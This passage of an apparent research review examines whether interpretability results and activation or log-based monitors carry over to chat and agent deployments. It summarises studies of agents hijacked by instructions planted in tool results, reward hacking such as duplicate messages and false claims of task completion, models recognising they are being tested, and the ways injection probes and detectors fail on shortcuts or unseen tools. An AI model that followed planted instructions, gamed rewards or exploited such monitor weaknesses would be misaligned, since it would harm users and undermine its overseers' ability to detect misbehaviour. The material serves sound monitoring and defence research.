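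A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 0.3 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300 percent, which average to 188 percent. Scores of 87 percent on a template and 60 percent on conversations would therefore be hard to interpret unless both tests used the same procedure.

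Often the test can't be run on conversations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, has to give both prompts in a pair the same number of tokens, because common methods compare activations position by position. It supports discovery on 15 built-in tasks, but it includes an instruction-following test only for evaluating models, because those prompts have no natural matching prompt. For example, "Help me write a tactful reply to my landlord" has no obvious match, and no single token is obviously the wrong answer.

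### Changing the prompt

Wang and colleagues did try one change to the prompts, adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, as in "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna had a good day. Ben gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the three-step algorithm discards both and returns no answer. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. When the added sentence repeated "Ben" instead, errors stayed below 1 percent.

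So the circuit helped the team predict where the model would struggle. But GPT-2 still preferred the right name on 77 percent of these prompts, which the algorithm can't explain. Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on variants for which the algorithm should fail, and the circuit still worked. The model reused all the circuit's heads in their original roles and only added some connections from the input. This supports all three claims about transfer, though only for one small model and for prompts close to the original templates. It also suggests that the heads explain the model's behavior better than the algorithm the researchers proposed for them.

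Results are less encouraging when the wording changes more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that shared a task but came from different templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either, as Galichin and colleagues did for latents. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The book on the table" followed by "is" or "are". In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups.

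Random error in the search can't easily explain this, since it would have lowered the overlap within each group too. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and in a task about comparing years, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made the model favour singular ones when they used it on a different sentence.

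Their results count against the claim that the same components matter. They are weaker evidence on whether the components do the same job, since two different sets of connections could carry out the same algorithm. Wu and colleagues doubt that this is happening and suspect that the models have learned several redundant algorithms. They also tested models trained to use very few connections, hoping these would have one circuit per task. In these models, the overlap between templates was higher, but so was the overlap between unrelated tasks.

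Milder rewording has a much smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text, which many developers now use them to do. It rephrases instructions such as "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" and traces the circuit again in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In one case, the old and new circuits shared 75 percent of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65 to 70 percent, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample would. The circuits changed more when the prompt's field labels were also renamed, with an overlap of 39 to 56 percent in one comparison.

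These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. The rating prompts changed the instruction but not the text being rated, while a new template changes the sentence the model has to parse. The judges are also far larger models. Neither study tested whether a circuit found on one wording was sufficient on another.

Circuits that differ from prompt to prompt may still share a stable core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal features contribute to a probe's score, using 100 prompts for each concept. The resulting circuits differed in their peripheral features but shared a set of central ones. They overlapped most for toxicity and sentiment, where the central features respond to particular words. This overlap is good evidence that the same components matter across the prompts in the sample. But features tied to particular words may not recur when a user expresses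 the same thing in other words or another language, as happened with the "living room" latent.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the consistency of a model's circuits across versions of a task predicts whether the model can handle longer problems or ones with a new structure. If so, a circuit that stops applying to long inputs may be an early sign that the model is becoming unreliable on them. The paper also reports that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more consistent, so circuits traced on prompts that demand an immediate answer may look less stable than the ones a chat model uses when it reasons first.

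### Changing the model

Circuits have survived further training rather well. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how the base model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 heads and then tested exactly the same heads in three models that other training had produced from Llama-7B:

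| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, adjusting all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right, so the original heads still matter. They are nearly sufficient in the conversational model and less so in the arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models directly for circuits, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

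They also tested what the heads do. For example, one group of heads finds the position of the right object in the list, and another fetches the object from that position. They took activations from a second prompt, in which the answer was at a different position, and inserted them while the model processed the first prompt. If a group encodes position, the model should then name whatever object is at the new position in the first prompt's list. The groups had the same roles in all four models. Inserting the fetching heads' outputs from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level.

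This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a circuit's components keep the same functions when developers turn a base model into a chat model. But Vicuna was tested on the same box sentences as Llama, in which nobody moves an object between boxes. In a chat, a user might say three messages later that an object is now somewhere else. Faithfulness here is also a ratio of accuracies, and two systems can both be right 65 percent of the time while failing on different prompts.

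A model can keep performing a task even when the components responsible for it change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head, which specialised in continuing sequences such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. The model's performance hardly changed.

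To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the IOI circuit contributed throughout training. The contributions stayed high in all the models that learned the task, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest of these models didn't use heads that detect duplicates. The study therefore supports the claim that the algorithm stays the same, but is evidence against assuming that particular heads keep their roles. A monitor built around that first name mover would have stopped working partway through training. Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuit afresh at each stage, so they did not test whether an earlier circuit was still sufficient later. They also used simple tasks and no fine-tuning, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

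Some evidence suggests that IOI is an unusually stable case. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models made from them by further training. Much of the IOI circuit survived that training, but on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the most important connections moved to much earlier layers, from an average of layer 16.5 to layer 4.8 in one comparison. A researcher who had tested only IOI would have missed this shift, although turning a model into a diffusion model is a bigger change than chat training.

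Changing the training text may have no visible effect if the new text is similar enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) follows a small GPT-2 model whose training data switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText, both collections of web text. Five heads that continue repeated sequences kept their role throughout. The paper notes that a switch to code or another language, which it did not test, might cause changes that this one could not.

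### Explanations that fit only one dataset

To claim that a component does the same job on new inputs, researchers must first know what its job was. They often infer this from the inputs that activate the component most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can mislead, because the answer can change with the dataset. One neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, was most active on Quora questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the same neuron was most active for historical events with dates, and in novels, for people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

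"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful. The paper's preferred explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction are then likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. A label based on web text can therefore be accurate for web text but useless for chat logs.

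Tests on artificial inputs offer some protection against findings that hold only for the template. Wang and colleagues confirmed that their duplicate-detecting heads also attend to repeated tokens in random sequences, so at least that behavior doesn't depend on sentences about shops and drinks.

A simplified model that is sufficient on familiar inputs may also be less so on others. The simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* matched the originals less closely on unfamiliar inputs, and in the code-completion models the gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying a single attention head that copies such words reduced agreement with the original to 75 percent on repeated names in Java, and to as little as 61 percent in programming languages the model had not seen. Predictions of spaces and keywords suffered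 less, probably because they depend mostly on nearby text. Coding agents constantly have to repeat file and variable names from far back in their input, so a simplified explanation could be least accurate on a skill they rely on. However, the gap did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting, and these models were tiny.

### Natural questions instead of templates

Since about 2025, some researchers have traced a model's computation on a single prompt instead of looking for one circuit per skill. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) did this for multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. On average, a circuit with about 5,000 connections, 1.3 percent of the model's total, reproduced roughly 60 percent of the model's behaviour on a question.

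They first had to replace the usual faithfulness score, which breaks down on natural questions. In one example, they subtracted the average probability of the wrong options from that of the right one. The full model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on a corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives

(0.10 + 0.16)/(−0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26/0.12, or about 220 percent

The circuit favoured the right answer where the model slightly favoured a wrong one. The usual score counts this as more than full success. Wu and Barez's replacement score penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, and the circuit scores zero on it.

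The standard search method also did badly, needing about a quarter of all connections to beat a random selection on astronomy questions. Wu and Barez noticed that when the search failed on a question, it could succeed on a paraphrase, and that the paraphrase's circuit then worked on the original. Their improved method therefore tries several candidate circuits and keeps the most faithful one. A circuit that is sufficient for one wording is thus sometimes sufficient for another. But the method chooses each circuit by testing it on the same question it is meant to explain, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how well a circuit would do on a new question.

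*Attribution graphs* are another way to explain how a model processes a single prompt. They replace parts of the model with sparse approximations, similar to dictionaries, and show how the resulting features influence each other and the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search through the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. A language model narrowed them down to ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the text had mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. This is a plausible finding about ordinary text, but one graph can't show whether the same features play this role in other sentences.

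Some researchers therefore combine graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools them across several phrasings of the same fact and discards features that respond in opposite directions to different phrasings. The remaining features are consistent partly because the method removed the inconsistent ones, so someone would still need to test them on phrasings the method hadn't used.

None of these studies tests a circuit found on a template in a conversation. Outside some early work on web agents, the closest inputs are exam questions and rating prompts. Testing in chat is difficult partly because a reply may have hundreds of tokens and many acceptable versions, so there is no single pair of tokens to compare. Vicuna would be a good place to start because Prakash and colleagues have already identified the 72 heads and their roles. Researchers could spread the box sentences over several turns of a chat,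 let the user move an object, and measure whether those heads still locate it.

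## Case studies of interpretability tools on working agents

In a chat version of the box experiment, researchers would still write every message, so they could change one detail and keep the rest fixed. They have much less control over an agent's run, because each action adds a record of the action and a new web page or tool result to the input. Two runs of the same task can therefore reach different web pages after one click. A probe fitted at the first step may also have to work at the tenth, on a much longer input.

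### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied probes, steering, patching and a dictionary to one real failure. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, running on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three of the agent's previous steps and a list of available actions, with an instruction to choose from that list.

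Over 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6 percent of them named an element that wasn't on the list. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax's website, for instance, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, though it could have clicked "Shop". Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", so the agent seems to choose a strategy and then name the element that the strategy needs.

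A short script could catch all these errors by comparing each action with the list, so a probe isn't needed to detect them. But the errors are a convenient test case for probes, because the same comparison automatically gives researchers exact labels.

The team fitted linear probes at each of the model's 28 layers, keeping all the steps of an episode in either the training or the test data. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80. The probes did much better just before the model named the element, even at the first layer. By then, however, the model had written a one-sentence thought and the type of action, which may be enough to predict the element, since an agent that has just written "TYPE" is probably about to name a search box.

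The team then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations, pointing toward valid actions. They counted how many invented actions became valid and how many valid ones became invented. Finally, they replaced the JSON action list, a data format full of braces and quotation marks, with a numbered list in Markdown. The element names stayed the same, and they did not refit the direction. These are the results at layer 17, with the direction added just before the model named the element:

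| Steering strength | Fixed, JSON list | Broken, JSON list | Fixed, numbered list | Broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering fixed nothing in the JSON format and broke 97 percent of valid actions.

If the rates at strength 40 held for the whole dataset, 326 of every 1,000 actions would be invented before steering. Steering would fix 278 of them and make 47 of the 674 valid ones invalid, so the share of invented actions would fall from about 33 to 10 percent. An action counts as fixed if it appears on the list, but it may still be the wrong link to click. The 85 percent fix rate is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 invented actions, 35 of them fixed.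 At the end of the prompt, where the probe gives its early warning, steering fixed at most 41.5 percent.

The change of format also lowered the probe's accuracy substantially. The steering results for the numbered list appear to come from only 31 invented actions, so the size of the drop in steering's effect is uncertain, but the drop appears at all three strengths. The new prompt also told the model to answer in the list format, which changed the text just before the steering position as well as the input. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction combines information about the failure with information about the format. It can't be only about the format, since steering with it still fixed more than half of the invented actions.

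This is a problem for anyone using such a direction in a product, because a developer might reformat a tool list in a routine update without thinking of it as a change to the model's inputs. Fitting the probe on several formats might help, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

Other models also carry an early signal of tool-use mistakes. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and dropped the least accurate ones. They fitted probes on the last token of each tool call to detect wrong calls, including those with plausible but incorrect values, which a script can't easily catch. The probes had AUROCs above 0.80 on most models and did better on larger ones.

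Probes trained on some types of error and tested on others still had an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. This suggests the probes detect something more general than one type of error. However, the benchmark contains short single calls with tidy tool descriptions. The team also split the examples by whether the call was correct, not by tool, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on unseen tools.

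### Searching for the components responsible

Aghzal and colleagues had much less success finding the parts of the model that cause the agent to invent elements. They first disturbed one component at a time on steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, either by adding noise to an attention head or by multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten. Some disturbances produced invalid output, but it did not resemble the agent's own errors. One turned a valid element name into "VA R-" and a long number, while a typical natural error is "Search make, model, or keyword". A component can therefore be necessary for a valid answer without causing the agent to invent elements.

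Adjusting groups of components worked little better. The best of several dozen settings tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three feed-forward layers. It fixed 8.9 percent of invented actions and broke 2.4 percent of valid ones. Because valid actions are about twice as common as invented ones, this amounts to 29 fixes and 16 new errors per 1,000 actions.

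The team also tested which part of the prompt was responsible for the agent's choice, using cases where it had begun an element's name with "Search". Adding noise to the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. The list therefore influences the choice, but the test doesn't show which property of it matters. The relevant input also varies between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover the name from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

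Activation patching needs matched prompts, which the team tried to create by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and rerunning the step. The agent then invented an element only 38 percent of the time. The original and edited runs also diverged quickly. At the next step, they chose the same action in 28 percent of cases, and only about half of the words on either page appeared on both, so even a usable pair works for one step at most.

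Some of these obstacles would affect almost any agent. An agent that acts on a changing environment will diverge from its edited copy, and an agent with a record of its past actions can find the same information in more than one place. The failure to locate responsible components may not be specific to agents. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits in small models changed with the template even for one-sentence grammar tasks, and Aghzal and colleagues report no results from a simpler task on Qwen for comparison. Aghzal and colleagues also studied a single failure in one 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model might make this mistake less often, or for a different reason.

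### Dictionaries applied to agent runs

Aghzal and colleagues also tried a public dictionary of 131,072 latents for the same chat model. They picked the ten latents whose strength differed most between invented and valid actions, and interpreted each by the output tokens it makes more likely. Most of those tokens had no apparent connection to the failure. They attribute this to dictionaries trained on text lacking concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment.

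That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They examined only the last layer, where base-model dictionaries transferred worst in Llama and Dream. They also had no dictionary trained on agent runs to compare with theirs, so the problem could be the layer, the choice of latents or how they read them. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about which tokens they applied the dictionary to.

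Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got more out of a ready-made dictionary by using it to sort text. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate with and betray each other. They then fed the written game records to a much smaller model, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, and noted which of the 262,000 latents in a dictionary for Gemma were active. A record has about 50,000 tokens, so they cut it into overlapping 1,024-token passages. In 900 games from a successful training run, they looked for latents whose activity on the agent's own messages rose or fell as training went on.

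One latent showed that the agent was sending duplicate messages, which was unsurprising because each message earned 0.02 points of reward. While investigating, the team noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors. In another comparison, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game distinguished a successful training run from a failed one at the sixth batch of games, while their rewards diverged only at the ninth.

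These findings are about what the agent wrote. The dictionary describes how Gemma represents the game records, so it can't reveal a plan that Qwen computed but never wrote down. Cutting the records into short passages avoids the problems of long inputs, but it hides any connection between an early promise and a betrayal 20,000 tokens later. The study shows that latents for a chat model can pick out meaningful patterns in agent logs, but not that a dictionary can explain an agent's decisions.

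Yan and colleagues often learned little from single latents, so they had a language model group related ones. To test descriptions of the latents, they showed judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. With language models as judges, 26 of 29 descriptions of grouped latents significantly improved accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 for single latents. Results with human volunteers varied much more. A description of the agent dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no such switching.

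*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tests a monitor that reads an agent's own activations. The monitor produces a score for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. The score comes from a classifier on dictionary latents, trained to distinguish models fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples from models fine-tuned on harmless ones. Earlier work had used such scores on ordinary text generation, but Wilhelm and Kao put the fine-tuned models into a text-based game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming that the task was complete.

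In Qwen, the score at one step barely predicted whether the next action would be bad in any way, with an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and some facts about the situation raised this to 0.667. The score predicted the use of a shortcut better, with an AUROC of 0.769, and the additional information didn't improve that figure. The test included only 184 such actions.

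A model fine-tuned entirely on reward-hacking examples had the highest average score, but one fine-tuned on an equal mixture of reward-hacking and harmless examples used the shortcuts more. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that leads to cheating only when the environment offers an opportunity. If they are right, an operator can't assume that a threshold set on text generation will mean the same thing in an agent. They tested on held-out episodes from the same environments used in training, so the results don't cover unseen tools.

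### Detecting instructions planted in tool results

Most of the evidence on activation monitors for agents concerns prompt injections. In 2024, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, proposed a detector for *task drift*, which occurs when instructions in outside text pull a model away from the user's task. They record the activation on the last token after the model has read the user's request, and again after it has also read a retrieved document. The detector uses the difference:

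drift = (activation after the request and the document) − (activation after the request alone)

A linear classifier then predicts whether the document contained an instruction. Subtracting the first activation should remove much of what is specific to the request and leave mostly the document's effect.

The training documents were paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, some with a harmless instruction inserted, such as a trivia question. The best linear classifiers had AUROCs of at least 0.99 in all six models on unseen jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. On the team's harder private dataset, which included tool use, synthetic emails, several languages and documents of more than 10,000 tokens, the AUROC was 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

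The detector therefore transferred fairly well from short paragraphs, and data from the new setting removed most of the remaining error. The private dataset changes so many things at once that the result doesn't show what difference tool use made. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the method could be adapted to multi-turn conversations, but their tests used a single request followed by a document.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested agents over many turns on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents use simulated applications for banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in files or messages. The paper's linear probe uses the activation just before each of the agent's replies to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection, not whether the agent will obey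 it.

They trained the probes on two applications and tested them on the other two, with new attacks and new instructions to the agent. Each application has its own tools, so the test covers unseen tools as well as unseen tasks. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the team reports the layer that did best on the test data. A probe for one of the models reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. Probes fitted on the base versions of two models did about as well, at 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal doesn't depend on chat training.

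AUROC can hide a low detection rate here too, as Gao found for agent monitors. A more basic problem is that a probe may not detect what it was built to detect. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines a probe for an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. But it did equally well when the banner contained gibberish, and it couldn't tell malicious banners from gibberish ones (AUROC 0.489). Its AUROC was much lower for a blank coloured box, so it was reacting to the presence of banner text.

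The probe may have responded partly to meaning, because it tended to score malicious banners above harmless instructions in the same design, with an AUROC of 0.718. A probe trained on injections in text was no better than chance on banners. The study covers one model and 20 test runs and uses recorded histories instead of live browsing, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found similar shortcuts in AgentDojo, where injections appear at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer. They used Dong and colleagues' training method, which takes its negative examples from other moments in attacked runs. A classifier given no activations, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the text lengths, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

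To remove these clues, they compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. They also wrote *look-alikes*, harmless notices in the same eye-catching format as the attack. They then trained a new probe with both added to the training data, along with ordinary moments from clean runs and attacks without the special format. The table gives the share of cases each probe flagged, taking the median across six models. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications, and the other rows use the default threshold.

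| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

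Most of the improvement came from the new data. The new probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but that classifier, when trained on the old data, still flagged 59 percent of clean twins and 95 percent of look-alikes in familiar applications. Neither probe was trained on harmless instructions addressed to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, so the new probe's lower false alarm rate on these is good evidence that the additional data did more than teach it to recognise the test cases.

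In new applications, the low false alarm rates held up better than the detection rates. The new probe's scores were lower there, so at the default threshold it missed 42 percent of plain-text attacks. Results also varied a lot between models. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of clean twins, the new probe clearly beat the standard one for two models and did slightly worse for two others. It may have succeeded in familiar applications partly by recognising the attacker's bank account or email address, which AgentDojo reuses within each application.

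### Monitors that read logs of tool calls

Monitors can also use the log of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that such monitors work even when the developer keeps the model's weights private. But like activation monitors, they can fail on unseen tools, and researchers have measured this effect more precisely for log-based monitors.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs from five domains that share no tools. Giving the detectors new tasks with familiar tools made no measurable difference, but hiding the tools' names did. When all the names were hidden, the AUROC of one detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls, fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Its false positive rate, at a threshold fixed on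 the training data, rose from 4.5 to 73.7 percent. A simpler classifier that uses only general features, such as the number of steps and the length of tool outputs, stayed at an AUROC of 0.830.

The cause was an input that the network reserved for unknown tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so training had never adjusted that input. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training kept the false positive rate between 5 and 7 percent, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when every name was hidden. A team could use this fix before it knows which tools it will add.

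Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance on another benchmark, AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of them, a word-frequency classifier, reached 0.996 when the researchers trained it on AgentDojo itself. This high score is weak evidence of the classifier's ability, because checking for five fixed phrases from the attacks gives 0.998.

A language model given only the user's request and the agent's actions, with instructions to look for a goal the user didn't set, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. This result may be somewhat optimistic because Meta, which wrote the instructions, had already evaluated them on AgentDojo. If 2 percent of runs were hijacked, about nine in ten alarms would be false with Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor, and about two in three with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

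## What validation on deployment-like data would demand

A monitor whose alarms are false two times in three may still be worth running if an alarm only starts a quick second check, but not if it halts the agent. So a test of a monitor has to start from what an alarm will trigger, which inputs the monitor will receive, and how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Gao turns these conditions into a procedure and applies it to four monitoring tasks. None of the monitors passes as an alarm, though reading activations clearly improves two of them.

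### The claim and the cases it covers

Before any testing, Gao has researchers write down what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, what a competing detector may read, how they will set the threshold, and how serious a false alarm is. They also decide what counts as one case when they add up the alarms, and which cases count as the same task, so that near-copies can't appear in both the training and test data.

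Researchers can easily mistake what a monitor predicts. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) set up pairs of agents in which one presses the other for a secret, such as an access token, that the operator has told it never to share. A probe reads the second agent's activations before each of its outputs. On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless outputs. But when the operator's rule allowed sharing, almost every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret also crossed the threshold. The probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, and much less whether it breaks a rule, so it could raise many false alarms in a company whose agents routinely pass credentials to each other.

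The false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per check or per task. With ten independent checks per task, a 5 percent false positive rate per check flags about 40 percent of harmless tasks. If the checks aren't independent, the share can be anywhere from 5 percent, when all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, to 50 percent, when no task has more than one. Raghav's runs in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 checks. If those checks were independent, 69 percent of these runs would be expected to have a false alarm, but 59 percent did. With a threshold that flagged only about 5 percent of these runs, the probe caught 26 percent of the runs that leaked.

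Setting the threshold on whole runs avoids this problem. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that doesn't use activations, on agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor missed its false-alarm target when thresholds were set on single time windows, but met it when they were set on whole runs and the calibration data came from the same kind of machines as the test data.

### Replies from the model that will run

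A monitor in use runs on text the deployed model wrote in conversations with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can approximate this before a release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in live use. They didn't test any probes, but the model's activations on these replies would be realistic data for testing one.

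The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the live rates. The worst one was too low by a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. To find the cause, the team reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They concluded that with a perfectly reproduced setup, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Slightly outdated conversations caused less error than differences in tools and sampling software. Someone testing a probe could easily introduce a similar mismatch, for example by collecting activations without the tools that the product gives the model.

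Realistic conversations also make it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of the runs in each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Detecting a test could affect probes as well as behaviour, since Lampinen and colleagues changed a factuality probe's scores by telling the model it was under evaluation.

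Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and call outside services. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool responses, giving it the original run, a copy of the code from the right date, records of past tool calls, and read-only access to the network. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with all of them, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge were guessing. The experiment used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees, for which the company had the complete code. Few other organisations have such records.

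### Slices and simpler detectors

Error can be low on average but high in a rare slice of the data, so the slices that matter need their own figures. For example, the text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one harmless exam set and 26 percent in a harder one. A chemist would be wrongly flagged much more often than the system's average suggests.

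Checking a false-alarm limit separately for each application takes more data than checking one overall limit. Suppose an agent works in four applications and the operator wants 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent in all four. By the formula in the next part, each application needs 86 independent harmless cases, or 344 in total, compared with 59 for a single overall limit.

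Validation needs a text-only detector as a baseline because a probe's good score may have little to do with the model's internal state. Li and colleagues, whose banner probe reacted to gibberish, also tested probes on injections placed in a web page's text or in a tool's response, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer each prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. That classifier is unusable in practice because a deployed agent has no clean version to compare with. But its score means that a high AUROC on this test set would be no evidence that a probe detects malicious content.

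In principle, a text detector can always match a probe. The model computes its activations from the input with fixed weights, so, as Gao proves, they contain no information about the outcome that a reader with unlimited computation couldn't work out from the same input. The practical question is whether the probe outperforms a detector that is feasible to train and run. The answer depends heavily on which detector is used for comparison. Raghav's probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same examples and 0.75 for a language model with no training on the task. Comparing the probe only with the language model would have greatly overstated its advantage over text detectors.

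### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most 5 percent of harmless cases. The operator collects *m* independent harmless cases not used in training, takes the monitor's highest score in each case, and sets the threshold at the highest of these *m* scores. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds that threshold.

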